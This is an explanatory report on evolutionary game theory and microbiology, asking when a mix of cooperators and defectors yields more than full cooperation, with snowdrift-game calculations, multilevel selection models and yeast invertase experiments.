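# When tolerating some defectors makes a population of agents better off

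## What counts as defection and what counts as better off

In game theory and evolutionary biology, a cooperator is an agent that gives something up to produce a benefit others share. A defector withholds that contribution or breaks the cooperative rule, usually for its own gain. The agents can be people, firms, animals, single cells or computer programs. Researchers mostly study how cooperation survives when an agent gains more by defecting, and they usually assume that a population would do best if every agent cooperated.

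Yeast does not always fit that assumption. Most strains secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose, and neighbouring cells can eat those sugars too. About one strain in ten makes no invertase but still eats the glucose. Biologists call the producers "co-operators" and the others "cheats". Yet *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) found that cultures containing some cheats grew larger than cultures of co-operators alone.

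Whether this means that companies, markets or teams of AI agents also need a few defectors depends on how "defector" and "better off" are defined. People define both terms in quite different ways.

### Two drivers and a snowdrift

EvoLudo, a set of online tutorials on evolutionary games, describes two drivers on their way home who are caught in a blizzard and stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. Both get home even if only one shovels, but if both shovel, they split the work.

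Let *b* be the value of getting home and *c* the labour of clearing the whole drift. Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs: R when both cooperate, S for cooperating against a defector, T for defecting against a cooperator, and P when both defect. With *b* = 300 and *c* = 200, the payoffs match the values that one study used, according to the news report *'Snowdrift' game tops 'Prisoner's Dilemma' in explaining cooperation*.

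| Your payoff | The other driver shovels | The other driver stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| You shovel | R = b − c/2 = 200 | S = b − c = 100 |
| You stay in the car | T = b = 300 | P = 0 |

Any game in which T > R > S > P is a snowdrift game. A player does best by doing the opposite of their partner, staying put if the partner shovels and shoveling if the partner doesn't. In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, S is below P, so defecting is best whatever the partner does.

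Take a large population of drivers who meet at random in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing well. If half of them shovel, a shoveller earns 200 or 100 with equal chance and a driver who stays in the car earns 300 or 0, so both average 150. If more than half shovel, staying in the car earns more and the share of shovellers falls. If fewer than half shovel, shovelling earns more and their share rises. Half and half is therefore the stable mix, meaning the shares to which a population returns after a small disturbance. The best mix is the shares that give the highest population welfare, whether or not they are stable. In this game, welfare is highest when everyone shovels, which gives an average of 200. The plain snowdrift game therefore explains why cheats and co-operators might live side by side in yeast, but it gives no reason to expect the culture to grow larger as a result.

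The open road is a public good, a benefit that everyone in the group can use, whoever provided it. *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight features that different writers have stressed in defining public goods. Most concern either how hard it is to keep people out or whether one person's use leaves less for the next. It is hard to stop people from using street lighting, and one person's use leaves no less for others. It is also hard to stop people from fishing in the sea, but every catch leaves fewer fish. The glucose in a yeast culture is more like the fish than the street lighting. This matters later in the report because a good that can run out can also be wasted.

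### Free-riders, cheats and other defectors

The driver who stays in the car is a free-rider, a defector that takes the shared benefit without contributing but does no further harm. A driver who stole the other's shovel would be a saboteur, a worse kind of defector. Most of the evidence that defectors can be harmless or even useful concerns free-riders, and it doesn't automatically apply to saboteurs.

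Economists know the payoffs in the table as the game of chicken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not class chicken as a free rider problem, because two motorists speeding toward each other produce nothing. In the snowdrift version, however, someone has to do work that benefits both players.

"Cheat" is a narrower term than "defector". The review *The evolution of cheating in viruses* reserves "cheat" for individuals that avoid the cost of cooperation while still benefiting from the cooperation of others. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* distinguishes defection, exploitation and cheating in a bacterium whose cells gather to form spores. A strain defects if it makes significantly fewer spores on its own than the ancestral strain, exploits its partners if it makes proportionally more spores with them than alone, and cheats only if that exploitation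 gives it an advantage over them. Under these definitions, a defector may simply perform poorly and gain nothing from defecting.

Some researchers doubt that this vocabulary belongs in the yeast case at all. MacLean and colleagues observe that once extra producers lower everyone's growth, "it is hard to see invertase production as co-operation". Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, go further. They argue that words like "cheater" and "free-rider" imply the standard predictions of game theory, which hold only if the game is the sole source of differences in growth. It isn't in yeast, because producers keep about one per cent of the glucose they make, which gives them a head start in pure sucrose even when they are rare. Tarnita and Traulsen prefer to start from ecological models, which give each type its own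 growth rate.

The objection is partly right. If producing more of a thing hurts everybody, an agent that stops producing it is no longer withholding a benefit, and "defectors help" reduces to "overproduction hurts". But in less extreme cases, the work still benefits others, only by less than the worker loses. A tenth shoveller on a small drift might spend an hour in the cold to save the other drivers half a minute between them. A driver who leaves the work to the other nine then raises the group's total while still free-riding by any ordinary standard. It seems best to base the labels on the kind of act (making the enzyme, picking up the shovel) and to treat its effect on the group as an open question.

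### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a population is better off with some defectors may be making any of these claims:

1. Some mixture of cooperators and defectors yields more than full cooperation.
2. The stable mix yields more than full cooperation.
3. A population with defectors lasts longer, or withstands shocks better, than one without them.
4. Defectors do harm, but removing them would cost more than the harm they do.

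A productive mixture is of little use if the population doesn't stay at it. Natural selection and imitation favour whatever benefits the individual, and neither process holds a population at the shares that give the highest yield. The population might pass through the best mix and settle somewhere worse than full cooperation. Yeast seems to avoid this outcome. In MacLean and colleagues' model, the stable mix differs from the best mix but still outperforms a culture of only producers.

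A population's size can also be a poor guide to its ability to survive shocks. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) found that yeast populations with cheats settled at a size less than ten per cent smaller than those without, but could survive only about a fifth of the shock that pure cooperators could. By contrast, in the model in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), fast-breeding cheaters help cooperators to persist, provided that a group's survival depends on how it compares with other groups.

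Tolerating defectors because removing them would cost too much is different, because the defectors still do damage. A bus company may put up with some fare-dodging because enough inspectors to end it would cost more than the lost fares. One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask what would happen if every defector could be turned into a cooperator for free. The bus company would gain, but a yeast culture at its best mix of producers and non-producers would end up smaller. Cheaper ticket inspection would therefore be a reason to tolerate fewer fare-dodgers, whereas a cheaper way of removing non-producing yeast would be no reason to use it.

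### Whose payoffs, over what period

Population welfare is the total or average payoff of the agents counted, minus the cost of any enforcement. The analyst has a choice to make about almost every part of this definition.

If both drivers shovel, they earn 200 each, or 400 in total. If one shovels while the other stays in the car, the shoveller earns 100 and the other driver earns 300, so the total is still 400. But the shoveller has lost half her payoff, and an analyst who thinks a free-rider's gains deserve no weight would report a large loss.

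In a growing population, "better off" can mean more individuals or faster growth. MacLean and colleagues measured the number of cells left once the sugar had run out. In their model, both this number and the growth rate peaked when non-producers were present, but the two measures may not agree in other populations.

Whether punishment appears to make a group better off also depends on how long the study runs. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, people played forty rounds of a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. In some groups, members could punish each other by giving up some of their own earnings to reduce another member's. In the early rounds, these groups earned less than groups whose members could only express disapproval, because each punishment reduced the earnings of both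 people involved. Their earnings rose as the game went on. If the experiment had stopped early, punishment would have appeared only to lower earnings.

Population welfare can also include the cost of enforcement, as it does in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose an institution spends 10 to cut a defector's payoff by 30. By that paper's measure, welfare immediately falls by 40: the 10 the institution spent plus the 30 the defector lost. Any gain has to come later, from agents who change their behaviour. If the institution instead spends the 10 on a reward worth 10 to a cooperator, the total stays the same, because the money has only changed hands. An analyst who ignores the institution's spending or the defector's loss may reach the opposite conclusion about the same policy.

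The full suppression cost also includes everything else spent or lost in reducing defection, such as monitoring and the harm to wrongly accused cooperators. In this model the institution never accuses the wrong agent, but even then it matters whether it aims to maximize cooperation or welfare. Han, Duong and Perc (2024) found in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* that the incentives that produce the most cooperation are often not the ones that produce the most welfare.

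Finally, an interaction can have externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on agents outside it and are missing from its participants' payoffs. Whether there is a free rider problem can depend on which agents the analyst counts as participants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of climate change. Among nations that persist over centuries, it is a free rider problem, since all of them end up worse off than if all had cut their emissions. Among individuals it seems not to be one, because today's old and rich pass most of the harm to people who are younger, poorer or not yet born, and would not themselves have gained from cutting emissions. Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others, so defecting from it can help the others. When firms agree to keep prices high, the firm that breaks the agreement is the defector, but its customers benefit.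 If the analyst leaves out the customers, the defection looks purely harmful.

### What experiments, simulations and theory can settle

Researchers can test a mechanism by experiment. If they think mixing strains helps a culture because it prevents waste, they can grow the same strains under conditions where little waste occurs and see whether the advantage disappears. The result applies most directly to those strains in that laboratory, and MacLean and colleagues warn that yeast in the wild may behave differently.

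A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, so those are the first thing to check. Babajanyan and colleagues assume that groups die at a constant overall rate, however many there are. They concede that few real populations are likely to work that way, but when they relaxed the assumption in a second simulation, of a bacterial film, their main results still held. Such a model can show that cheaters could keep cooperation going, but finding out whether they do in any actual population takes observation.

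A theoretical result holds for every population whose payoffs meet its conditions, but it doesn't show that any population meets them. Sometimes the definition of a social dilemma already determines whether defectors can make a population better off. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), a paper on artificial agents that learn by trial and error, counts a two-player game as a social dilemma only if two cooperators together earn more than a cooperator and a defector do, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) keeps the same requirement. Two cooperators must also earn more than two defectors. No pair can then earn more than two cooperators, so no mixture of cooperators and defectors can earn more than full cooperation, whatever the agents learn. The two drivers fall just outside this definition, because they earn 400 between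 them whether one or both of them shovel.

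## When a mixture can beat full cooperation in theory

For some payoffs with the snowdrift ranking T > R > S > P, a mixture of cooperators and defectors earns more on average than full cooperation, though agents who follow their own payoffs rarely stay at that mixture. In the plain snowdrift game, drivers earn the most on average when everyone shovels, and MacLean and colleagues note that theorists commonly suppose the same of such games in general. This idea is called the "conspiracy of doves", after the hawk-dove game, a version of the snowdrift game in which animals contest a resource. The population would supposedly be best off if every animal played the peaceful dove.

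### The best mix

Take a large population in which a share *x* of the agents cooperate, and pair the agents at random. With probability x², both members of a pair cooperate and earn R each. With probability 2x(1 − x), one cooperates and the other defects, and they earn S + T between them. With probability (1 − x)², both defect and earn P each. The average payoff per agent is therefore

W(x) = x²R + x(1 − x)(S + T) + (1 − x)²P

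When R > P, so that full cooperation beats full defection, a mixture is best exactly when S + T > 2R. If one agent in a fully cooperative population switches to defection, each pair it joins earns S + T instead of 2R, so the first few defectors raise the average if S + T is larger. If S + T is no larger than 2R, replacing it with 2R in the formula for W cannot lower the result, which becomes R − (1 − x)²(R − P). This is never above R, the average under full cooperation.

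The slope of W is zero at the top of the curve, which gives the share of cooperators in the best mix:

x(best) = (S + T − 2P) / 2(S + T − R − P)

Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, gives the same condition and formula. As long as R is above P, the best population is more than half cooperators, even where defectors help.

The textbook games sit exactly on the boundary, where S + T equals 2R. For the two drivers, both are 400. In the usual hawk-dove game, two doves split a resource worth V, while a hawk takes all of it from a dove, so the total is V either way. In these games, a pair's total falls only when both players defect, so rare defectors are nearly harmless because they seldom meet. If one driver in ten stays in the car, the average payoff falls from 200 to 198.

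A small change to the story crosses the boundary. Suppose that two shovellers get in each other's way, so each spends 120 on a drift that one of them could clear alone for 200. R drops to 180, so a pair earns 360 if both shovel and 400 if only one does. The average payoff is now highest when about 91 per cent of the population shovels.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, observes that the literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma often avoids games with S + T above 2R. In the popular donation game, a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. S + T is always below 2R in this game, because two cooperators produce the net benefit twice, while a cooperator paired with a defector produces it only once. This choice of examples may partly explain why full cooperation so often seems the obvious ideal.

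### The stable mix

A cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. If T is above R and S is above P, the two are equal at the stable mix:

x(stable) = (S − P) / (S − P + T − R)

At a stable mix, both types earn the same, so the population average equals a cooperator's payoff, xR + (1 − x)S. This is a weighted average of R and S, so it can exceed R only if S does. In a snowdrift game, R is above S by definition, so the stable mix is always worse than full cooperation, even when some other mixture would be better. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the population ends up with no cooperators and earns P, which is also below R.

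Two examples show how much turns on S. The payoffs are in the order T, R, S, P.

| | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | average 3 | average 3 |
| Best mix | 87.5% cooperators, average 3.06 | 75% cooperators, average 3.38 |
| Stable mix | 25% cooperators, average 1.5 | 66.7% cooperators, average 3.33 |

In the 6-3-1-0 game, a snowdrift game, a few defectors can raise average welfare by 2 per cent over full cooperation. But at the best mix a defector earns 5.25 and a cooperator only 2.75, so unless something limits the number of defectors, defection spreads until three agents in four are defectors and the population has lost half its welfare.

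In the 5-3-4-0 game the stable mix does beat full cooperation, and its average payoff is within about 1 per cent of the best possible. However, S is now above R, so a cooperator earns more beside a defector (4) than beside another cooperator (3). Cooperating still helps a defector, raising its payoff from 0 to 5, but it harms a fellow cooperator. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating beside a cooperator lowers its own payoff by 2 and its partner's by 1, so it's hard to see what the "defector" in such a pair is withholding.

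Cooney (2019), in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*, raises a similar doubt about games where S is also above T. Swapping the 5 and the 4 gives an example in which the best mix still has 75 per cent cooperators but the stable mix has 83 per cent, so agents following their own interests cooperate too much. Cooney suggests this may call into question what "cooperation" means.

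The share of cooperators is higher in the best mix than in the stable mix by (T − S) / [2(S + T − R − P)]. The two mixes coincide only if T equals S, meaning a defector earns the same as the cooperator it meets. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (2012), a simulation study, describes such a case, in which the best mix is half and half and any player who changes strategy lowers both their own performance and the group's.

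### Public goods with many contributors

Most public goods have more than two possible contributors, and their benefits can rise with contributions in many different ways. A bridge is useless until it is finished, while each extra street light adds a little less than the one before. The result about stable mixes covers all of these cases.

In a group of *n* members, *k* of whom contribute, every member receives a benefit B(k) and each contributor pays a cost *c*. Assume only that B never shrinks as contributors are added. At a stable mix of contributors and free-riders, both types earn the same, so the population average again equals what a contributor earns. That is B(k) − c, averaged over the groups contributors are in. No group can have more than *n* contributors, so this average can't exceed B(n) − c, which is what everyone earns under full cooperation.

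The proof requires that a contributor is never worse off because somebody else contributes too, which is the many-player version of requiring R to be at least as high as S. Grouping doesn't have to be random, B can rise smoothly or in steps, and the cost doesn't have to be fixed. If contributors share the work, as the two drivers do, each does less when there are more of them, which strengthens the case for full cooperation.

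An unstable mixture can still do better than full cooperation. The last contributor adds B(n) − B(n − 1) to the benefit of each of the *n* members and gives up *c*. If the total added is less than *c*, the group would gain if one member did not contribute. In the volunteer's dilemma, the last contributor adds nothing.

### One volunteer is enough

Suppose ten people each receive a benefit of 10 if at least one of them volunteers for a task, and volunteering reduces a person's payoff by 2. If all ten volunteer, each ends up with 8, and nine of them have wasted their effort.

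If each person decides independently, a volunteer earns 8 for certain, while someone who holds back earns 10 if at least one of the other nine volunteers and nothing otherwise. The two choices have the same expected payoff when the chance that all nine others hold back is 20 per cent. Each person then volunteers with a probability of about 16 per cent, and nobody volunteers about one time in six. The average payoff is 8, the same as when everyone volunteered, because the losses when the task goes undone cancel the savings in effort.

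| Arrangement | Chance that nobody volunteers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone volunteers | 0 | 8 |
| Stable mix: each volunteers with a 16% chance | 17% | 8 |
| Best random mix: each volunteers with a 35% chance | 1% | 9.17 |
| Each volunteers with a 10% chance | 35% | 6.31 |
| The group assigns one volunteer | 0 | 9.8 |

The last two rows have the same average number of volunteers, one in ten. When people volunteer at random, the average payoff is 6.31, and when the group assigns one person, it is 9.8. The higher payoff therefore comes from everyone knowing who will do the work, not from having nine free-riders.

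Assigning a volunteer also makes the mixture stable. At the best random mix, people who hold back earn about 9.8 and volunteers earn 8, so volunteering declines over time. An assigned volunteer earns 8 by doing the task and nothing by refusing, because no one else will step in. The other nine earn 10 and would earn only 8 if they joined in. Nobody gains by switching, although the volunteer earns less than the rest. If the group rotates the task, everyone averages 9.8 over ten rounds.

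But under a rota, the nine people resting are following the rule, because the group has asked them not to contribute that day. The example supports dividing labour but offers little support for tolerating people who skip their turn. If a member misses their assigned day, the group loses all of that day's benefit.

Two agents who meet repeatedly can arrange to take turns defecting without anyone assigning the roles. Each then averages (S + T)/2, which is more than R if S + T is above 2R. The average is 3.5 in the 6-3-1-0 game and 4.5 in the 5-3-4-0 game, well above the average from the best random mix. Taking turns does better because it avoids the pairs of two cooperators or two defectors that random pairing always produces.

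Nowak simulated populations whose members play such repeated games, copy more successful players and sometimes try a random new strategy. Two players using one strategy, SWAP, switch moves after a round in which one cooperated and the other defected. If they made the same move, each chooses its next move in effect at random, with equal odds, until their moves differ. When players could remember two rounds, large populations whose members tried new strategies often reached the highest possible payoff in all 289 games on Nowak's grid. They settled on full cooperation in games where that gave the highest payoff, and on alternation in games where alternation did.

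Players who remembered only one round often fell into what Nowak calls the "Hold-trap", adopting strategies in which one partner keeps cooperating and the other keeps defecting for long stretches. These strategies didn't reach the maximum payoff, and once they had spread, SWAP could no longer invade. In the simulations, the trap appeared in games where both S and T are above R. The 5-3-4-0 game meets that condition, unlike the 6-3-1-0 game. So payoffs that let a stable mix of strangers outperform full cooperation can also make it harder for regular partners with short memories to take turns.

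### Competition between groups

Strangers who meet once can't take turns. They might still reach the best mix if they live in competing groups, because groups near the best mix earn the most and should replace the others. Cooney tested this idea in a mathematical model with two levels of competition. Within each group, members who earn more reproduce faster, and each newborn replaces a random member of the same group. Groups with higher average payoffs likewise copy themselves faster, and each copy replaces a random group.

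With very many large groups, a single equation describes the process. Let f(t, x) be the density of groups with a share *x* of cooperators at time *t*, let π_C and π_D be the payoffs of cooperators and defectors in such a group, and let W̄ be the average payoff across all groups. Then

∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x [x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D) f] + λ f [W(x) − W̄]

The first term on the right describes competition within groups, which pushes each group toward its stable mix. The second describes competition between groups, in which groups with above-average payoffs multiply. The number λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

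One would expect a large enough λ to bring the population to the best mix, but it doesn't. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, give the long-run average payoff for the Prisoner's Dilemma once competition between groups is strong enough to sustain cooperation:

W̄ = R − (θ/λ)(T − R)

Here θ measures how scarce nearly all-cooperator groups were at the start, and it equals 1 if every group composition was equally common. The average payoff never rises above R, the payoff of full cooperation, however large λ becomes. Cooney and colleagues call this "the shadow of lower-level selection".

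The same formula applies to snowdrift games above a threshold given in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (Cooney, 2020). For the 6-3-1-0 game with θ = 1, the threshold is λ = 2. Below it, every group settles at the stable mix and averages 1.5. The average rises to 2.7 at λ = 10 and 2.97 at λ = 100. In the limit of infinitely strong competition, it approaches 3 and the groups gather at 75 per cent cooperators, the only mixture with the same average as full cooperation. Even then, they do not reach the best mix, which is 87.5 per cent cooperators.

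The reason is that the better mixtures descend from groups of nearly all cooperators. In any group with more cooperators than the stable mix, the cooperators' share keeps falling, so a group that is now 87.5 per cent cooperators had a higher share earlier, and its distant ancestors were close to full cooperation. Groups near full cooperation change very slowly because they have so few defectors to multiply, and they keep replenishing the better mixtures. If the population averaged more than R for long, these groups would be below average and would dwindle, and so would the supply of better mixtures.

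How much this matters depends on the game. In the 6-3-1-0 game, strong competition between groups nearly doubles welfare, from 1.5 to almost 3, which is only 2 per cent below the best possible. The shortfall is larger when full cooperation is barely better than full defection. When the two are equal (R = P), groups with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors do best, yet Cooney found that no amount of competition between groups could sustain any cooperation.

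In the 5-3-4-0 game, by contrast, groups made up almost entirely of cooperators earn less than groups at the stable mix, so competition between groups doesn't favor them. Cooney proved that in such games every group settles at the stable mix, whatever the value of λ. The population's payoff then averages 3.33, more than under full cooperation but slightly less than at the best mix.

*Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2024) varies the earlier model by having groups compete in pairs, with the winner replacing the loser, so a group's success depends on which rivals it faces. The simulations again suggest that a population can do no better than it would under full cooperation, but Alexiou and Cooney only conjecture this result, which has been proved for the earlier model.

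Cooney also asked whether the shadow disappears if cooperators tend to meet other cooperators. It can, but only because the best mix shifts toward full cooperation. Defectors are useful because of mixed pairs, and these become rarer as agents meet their own type more often. In the 6-3-1-0 game, if agents meet their own type with probability *r* and a random group member otherwise, full cooperation is the best state once *r* reaches one quarter.

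Some simulations had results that differed from Cooney's. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business*, group selection led to the mix of cooperators and defectors that maximized performance, and individual selection did not. Cooney mentions another simulation, by Boza and Számadó, in which competition between animal groups led to the optimal share of cooperators. They called the useful defectors "beneficial laggards".

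Group size may explain the difference. In Cooney's equation, groups are infinitely large and copy themselves exactly, so a group with more cooperators than the stable mix can never gain more. In a simulated group of ten, for example, cooperators can increase by chance, so a good mixture can arise without a nearly all-cooperator ancestor. If that is the explanation, the negative result is a poor guide to small groups but still a reasonable one to large groups that change gradually.

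### Where the negative result stops applying

The proofs about stable mixes rest on a few assumptions, and a population can escape the conclusion wherever one of them fails.

The most direct way for a stable mixture to beat full cooperation is for surplus cooperation to do harm. If contributors get in each other's way, or too much of the good leads to waste, a contributor can be worse off because others contribute. This happens in the yeast studied by MacLean and colleagues. Anyone who claims that a self-sustaining mixture outperforms full cooperation should therefore be able to identify the harm that the extra cooperators do, or show that one of the other exceptions applies.

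A rota, or a manager who decides how many people to put on a task, can also hold the mixture in place when payoffs are unequal. Cooney cites observations by Pruitt and colleagues of spiders that live in shared nests, where control over the birth rates of cheaters and cooperators can keep their shares at the best level. In all these cases, free-riders can keep earning more than contributors without becoming more common.

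The remaining exceptions concern what W(x) leaves out, such as the cost of suppressing defection. Turning the last 10 per cent of drivers into shovellers gains 2 per driver here, so, as with the bus company's fare-dodgers, it is a waste if it costs more than that.

W(x) also assumes that payoffs never change. Suppose that full cooperation earns 3 in four years out of five and nothing in the fifth, while some mixture earns 2.5 every year. The mixture then has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.4, and is less likely to die out in the bad year. Defectors may not provide this protection in practice. In Sanchez and Gore's yeast, they made the population more likely to die out when conditions worsened.

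Finally, the four payoffs leave out effects on outsiders. Suppose that in the 6-3-1-0 game, two cooperators who meet each reduce outsiders' total payoff by *h*, as two firms do when they agree to keep prices high. Counting outsiders' losses, full cooperation yields 3 − *h* per player. The stable mix yields 1.5 − *h*/16, because only one pair in sixteen consists of two cooperators. Once *h* exceeds 1.6, the stable mix is better overall than full cooperation, even though the players earn half as much.

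## Experiments with yeast, bacteria and ants

A mix of cooperators and defectors can sustain itself and do better than full cooperation if surplus cooperators do harm. Researchers have identified the probable source of that harm in yeast. Most of the experiments on other microbes described here found that cheats lowered output, and even in yeast the gain disappears under fairly ordinary conditions. Many idle ants may not be defectors, although they look like another example of useful ones.

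### Too much enzyme, too much glucose

MacLean and colleagues compared two strains of yeast that differed in a single gene, SUC2, which a cell needs in order to secrete invertase. They first checked that making the enzyme was a sacrifice. They grew both strains together for a day on a little glucose and no sucrose. Scarce glucose prompts producers to make invertase, but here the enzyme had nothing to split, so producers bore the cost and got nothing for it. Non-producers went through 4 per cent more doublings. The researchers then grew each strain alone on sucrose, and the producers grew about 20 per cent faster. (Non-producers can survive on their own because yeast cells can also take up sucrose whole, although they use it less efficiently than glucose.)

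By these tests, invertase was an ordinary public good: a burden to the cells that made it and useful to the group. In the main experiment, the researchers spread cells on agar plates containing 2 per cent sucrose, with producers starting at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the population. Once the sugar had run out, they washed the cells off and counted them. The count was highest in a mixture of producers and non-producers, whereas it would have kept rising up to 100 per cent producers if every extra producer helped. With only six starting shares, the experiment can locate the best mix only roughly.

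To find out why, MacLean and colleagues built a mathematical model of yeast metabolism based on known biochemistry. They did not design it to produce a peak, but it did. The model contains two kinds of waste.

One reason a mix of producers and non-producers can yield more cells than producers alone is the rate-efficiency trade-off. The faster a cell takes up sugar, the less it grows from each unit. When every cell is a producer, the cells split the sucrose quickly and release a lot of glucose at once, so they grow fast but use the glucose inefficiently. If non-producers replace a fifth of the producers, the glucose peak is lower and lasts longer, and the same sugar supports more cells. If they replace too many, most of the cells have to live on whole sucrose, which is also inefficient, so the yield is highest at an intermediate share of non-producers.

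The other kind of waste is unnecessary enzyme. Producers adjust their output of invertase to the glucose around them, not to the sucrose left to split. Abundant glucose suppresses production, while a moderate amount stimulates it. In the model, the sucrose runs out early, but producers keep using resources to make the enzyme for much of the remaining time.

MacLean and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why natural selection has not eliminated this behaviour. Yeast's sucrose receptor also responds to glucose, so a cell may be unable to tell the two sugars apart. Alternatively, a cell that already has the enzyme may be able to respond quickly when more sucrose arrives. If the second explanation is right, behaviour that is wasteful on a plate supplied with sugar only once could be useful in the wild, and non-producers might then do less good there than in the laboratory.

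### Three conditions for the peak

The researchers next changed the model one assumption at a time and found that the peak depended on three of them. Without any one of the three, a culture of producers alone did best.

| Condition | How the model removed it | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Cells use glucose less efficiently when it is plentiful | Cells got the same growth from each unit of glucose, however fast they took it up | No peak at 0.01% sucrose, but a peak at 0.1% |
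| Enzyme is costly, and production doesn't match the sucrose left | Producers matched their output to the sucrose and stopped when it ran out | None |
| Cells don't all share the sugars equally | Both strains were perfectly mixed | No peak in well-shaken flasks |

The test at very low sucrose works because glucose never becomes plentiful enough for cells to waste much of it. The peak returns at 0.1 per cent, which suggests that the mechanism does not need an unusually rich supply of sugar. The flask experiment is slightly weaker evidence. MacLean and colleagues ran it three times and saw no measurable peak, but they could have missed a small one.

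These experiments did not test the second condition on living yeast because there was no obvious way to give the cells better information about sucrose. The only evidence for it comes from the model. Lowering the metabolic burden of the enzyme from 4 to 2 per cent in the model also removed the peak.

Fixing one kind of waste is enough, even though the others remain, because producers also prevent waste by turning sucrose into sugars that cells use better. Under the standard conditions, when nearly all the cells are producers, an extra producer does more harm than good, so the culture is worse off. Removing one source of harm makes the benefit larger than the harm again.

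MacLean and colleagues argue that the conditions are common. People waste less food in a famine, for example, and few organisms know exactly how much of a public good their group needs. Each condition seems plausible separately, but the peak required all three at once. A group whose members could tell when to stop producing would not benefit from non-producers, at least in this model. The yeast experiments are good evidence that defectors can offset badly regulated cooperation, but much weaker evidence that groups in general benefit from having some defectors.

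MacLean and colleagues doubt that invertase production should be called cooperation, but their doubt applies only where producers are common and another producer adds to a glut. A cell that secretes invertase among non-producers feeds its neighbours.

### Where the mixture settles

On the agar plates, producers did better against non-producers when they were rare and worse when they were common, so neither strain should eliminate the other. From this pattern, MacLean and colleagues estimated that the two strains would grow equally well with about 38 per cent producers on plates where the strains were well mixed, and 46 per cent where they grew in separate patches, which let producers keep more of the glucose they made. Both estimates fall within the ranges their model had given, 31 to 39 per cent and 42 to 55 per cent.

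However, it is only in the model that yeast at this stable mix outgrows a culture of producers alone. The researchers estimated the stable shares from single rounds of growth. They did not grow cultures for many rounds until the mix settled and then measure the yield.

Arnold reported in *Cheating yeast help group* that Jeff Gore, a biophysicist not involved in the work, raised this problem at the time. Gore said that if the two types grow at different rates, their ratio will change, so the question is what the population will evolve into.

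Sanchez and Gore later grew mixtures of producer and non-producer yeast in shaken liquid containing sucrose, and every day they moved one part in 667 of each culture into fresh liquid. The size of the cultures and the share of producers rose and fell at first. When producers were plentiful, so was glucose, and non-producers grew faster because they didn't use energy to make the enzyme. As producers became scarce, glucose ran short and the culture shrank. The small amount of glucose that each producer keeps for itself then gave producers the advantage, and their share recovered.

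The swings died down when producers made up about 9 per cent of the cells. The mixtures then contained 57,800 cells per microlitre, compared with 59,600 in cultures of producers alone, a difference smaller than the measurement uncertainty. A small minority of producers could therefore feed almost as many cells as a culture of producers alone. But the non-producers did not raise the cell density, which fits the absence of a peak in MacLean and colleagues' shaken flasks.

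In *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics*, Liu, Wild and West (2023) used a model to study why some mixtures of cheats and cooperators never settle. In their main analysis, lasting cycles occurred only if the population crashed regularly and cheats did better when it was dense. Cooperators gain ground after each crash, and cheats overtake them as the population fills up again. Many laboratory cultures of bacteria approach a steady share of cheats, while viruses grown in culture often cycle, a pattern virologists call the von Magnus effect. In a cycling population, the yield depends on when one measures it, so a single measurement could make the cheats look better or worse than they are on average.

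### What non-producers cost in a crisis

Sanchez and Gore's two kinds of culture were similar in size at their usual daily dilution, but a difference appeared when the researchers made conditions harsher.

| Change in conditions | Surviving cultures of producers alone | Surviving mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| A single 32,000-fold dilution, then back to normal | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| A sudden, lasting rise in daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
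| The same rise in two steps, ten days apart | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A rough calculation from the reported densities shows why the mixtures were so fragile. After the 32,000-fold dilution, a well that had held only producers would start again with about 370 of them. A mixed well would start with a similar number of cells, but only about 30 would be producers. Yeast needs a minimum density of producers to make enough glucose for rapid growth, and 30 were too few.

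In the last row of the table, conditions worsened in steps, and every mixture had time to adjust. Non-producers were dangerous only when conditions worsened suddenly.

Sanchez and Gore tested only dilution, though they expect a brief change in temperature, acidity or sugar to have similar effects. They found that non-producers destroyed resilience in shaken liquid, while MacLean and colleagues found that non-producers raised the yield on agar plates. Neither study tested whether a mixture that benefits from non-producers on an agar plate would also be the first to die in a crisis. This seems likely, because a plate with fewer producers has fewer cells that can restart the supply of glucose, but spatial structure might protect some of them.

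Dilution is a temporary shock or a change that the yeast can already survive. A population may also face a change so severe that it will die out unless it evolves. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a better-adapted mutant appears and spreads in time to save the population. Goldberg and Friedman (2021) simulated this process in *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*.

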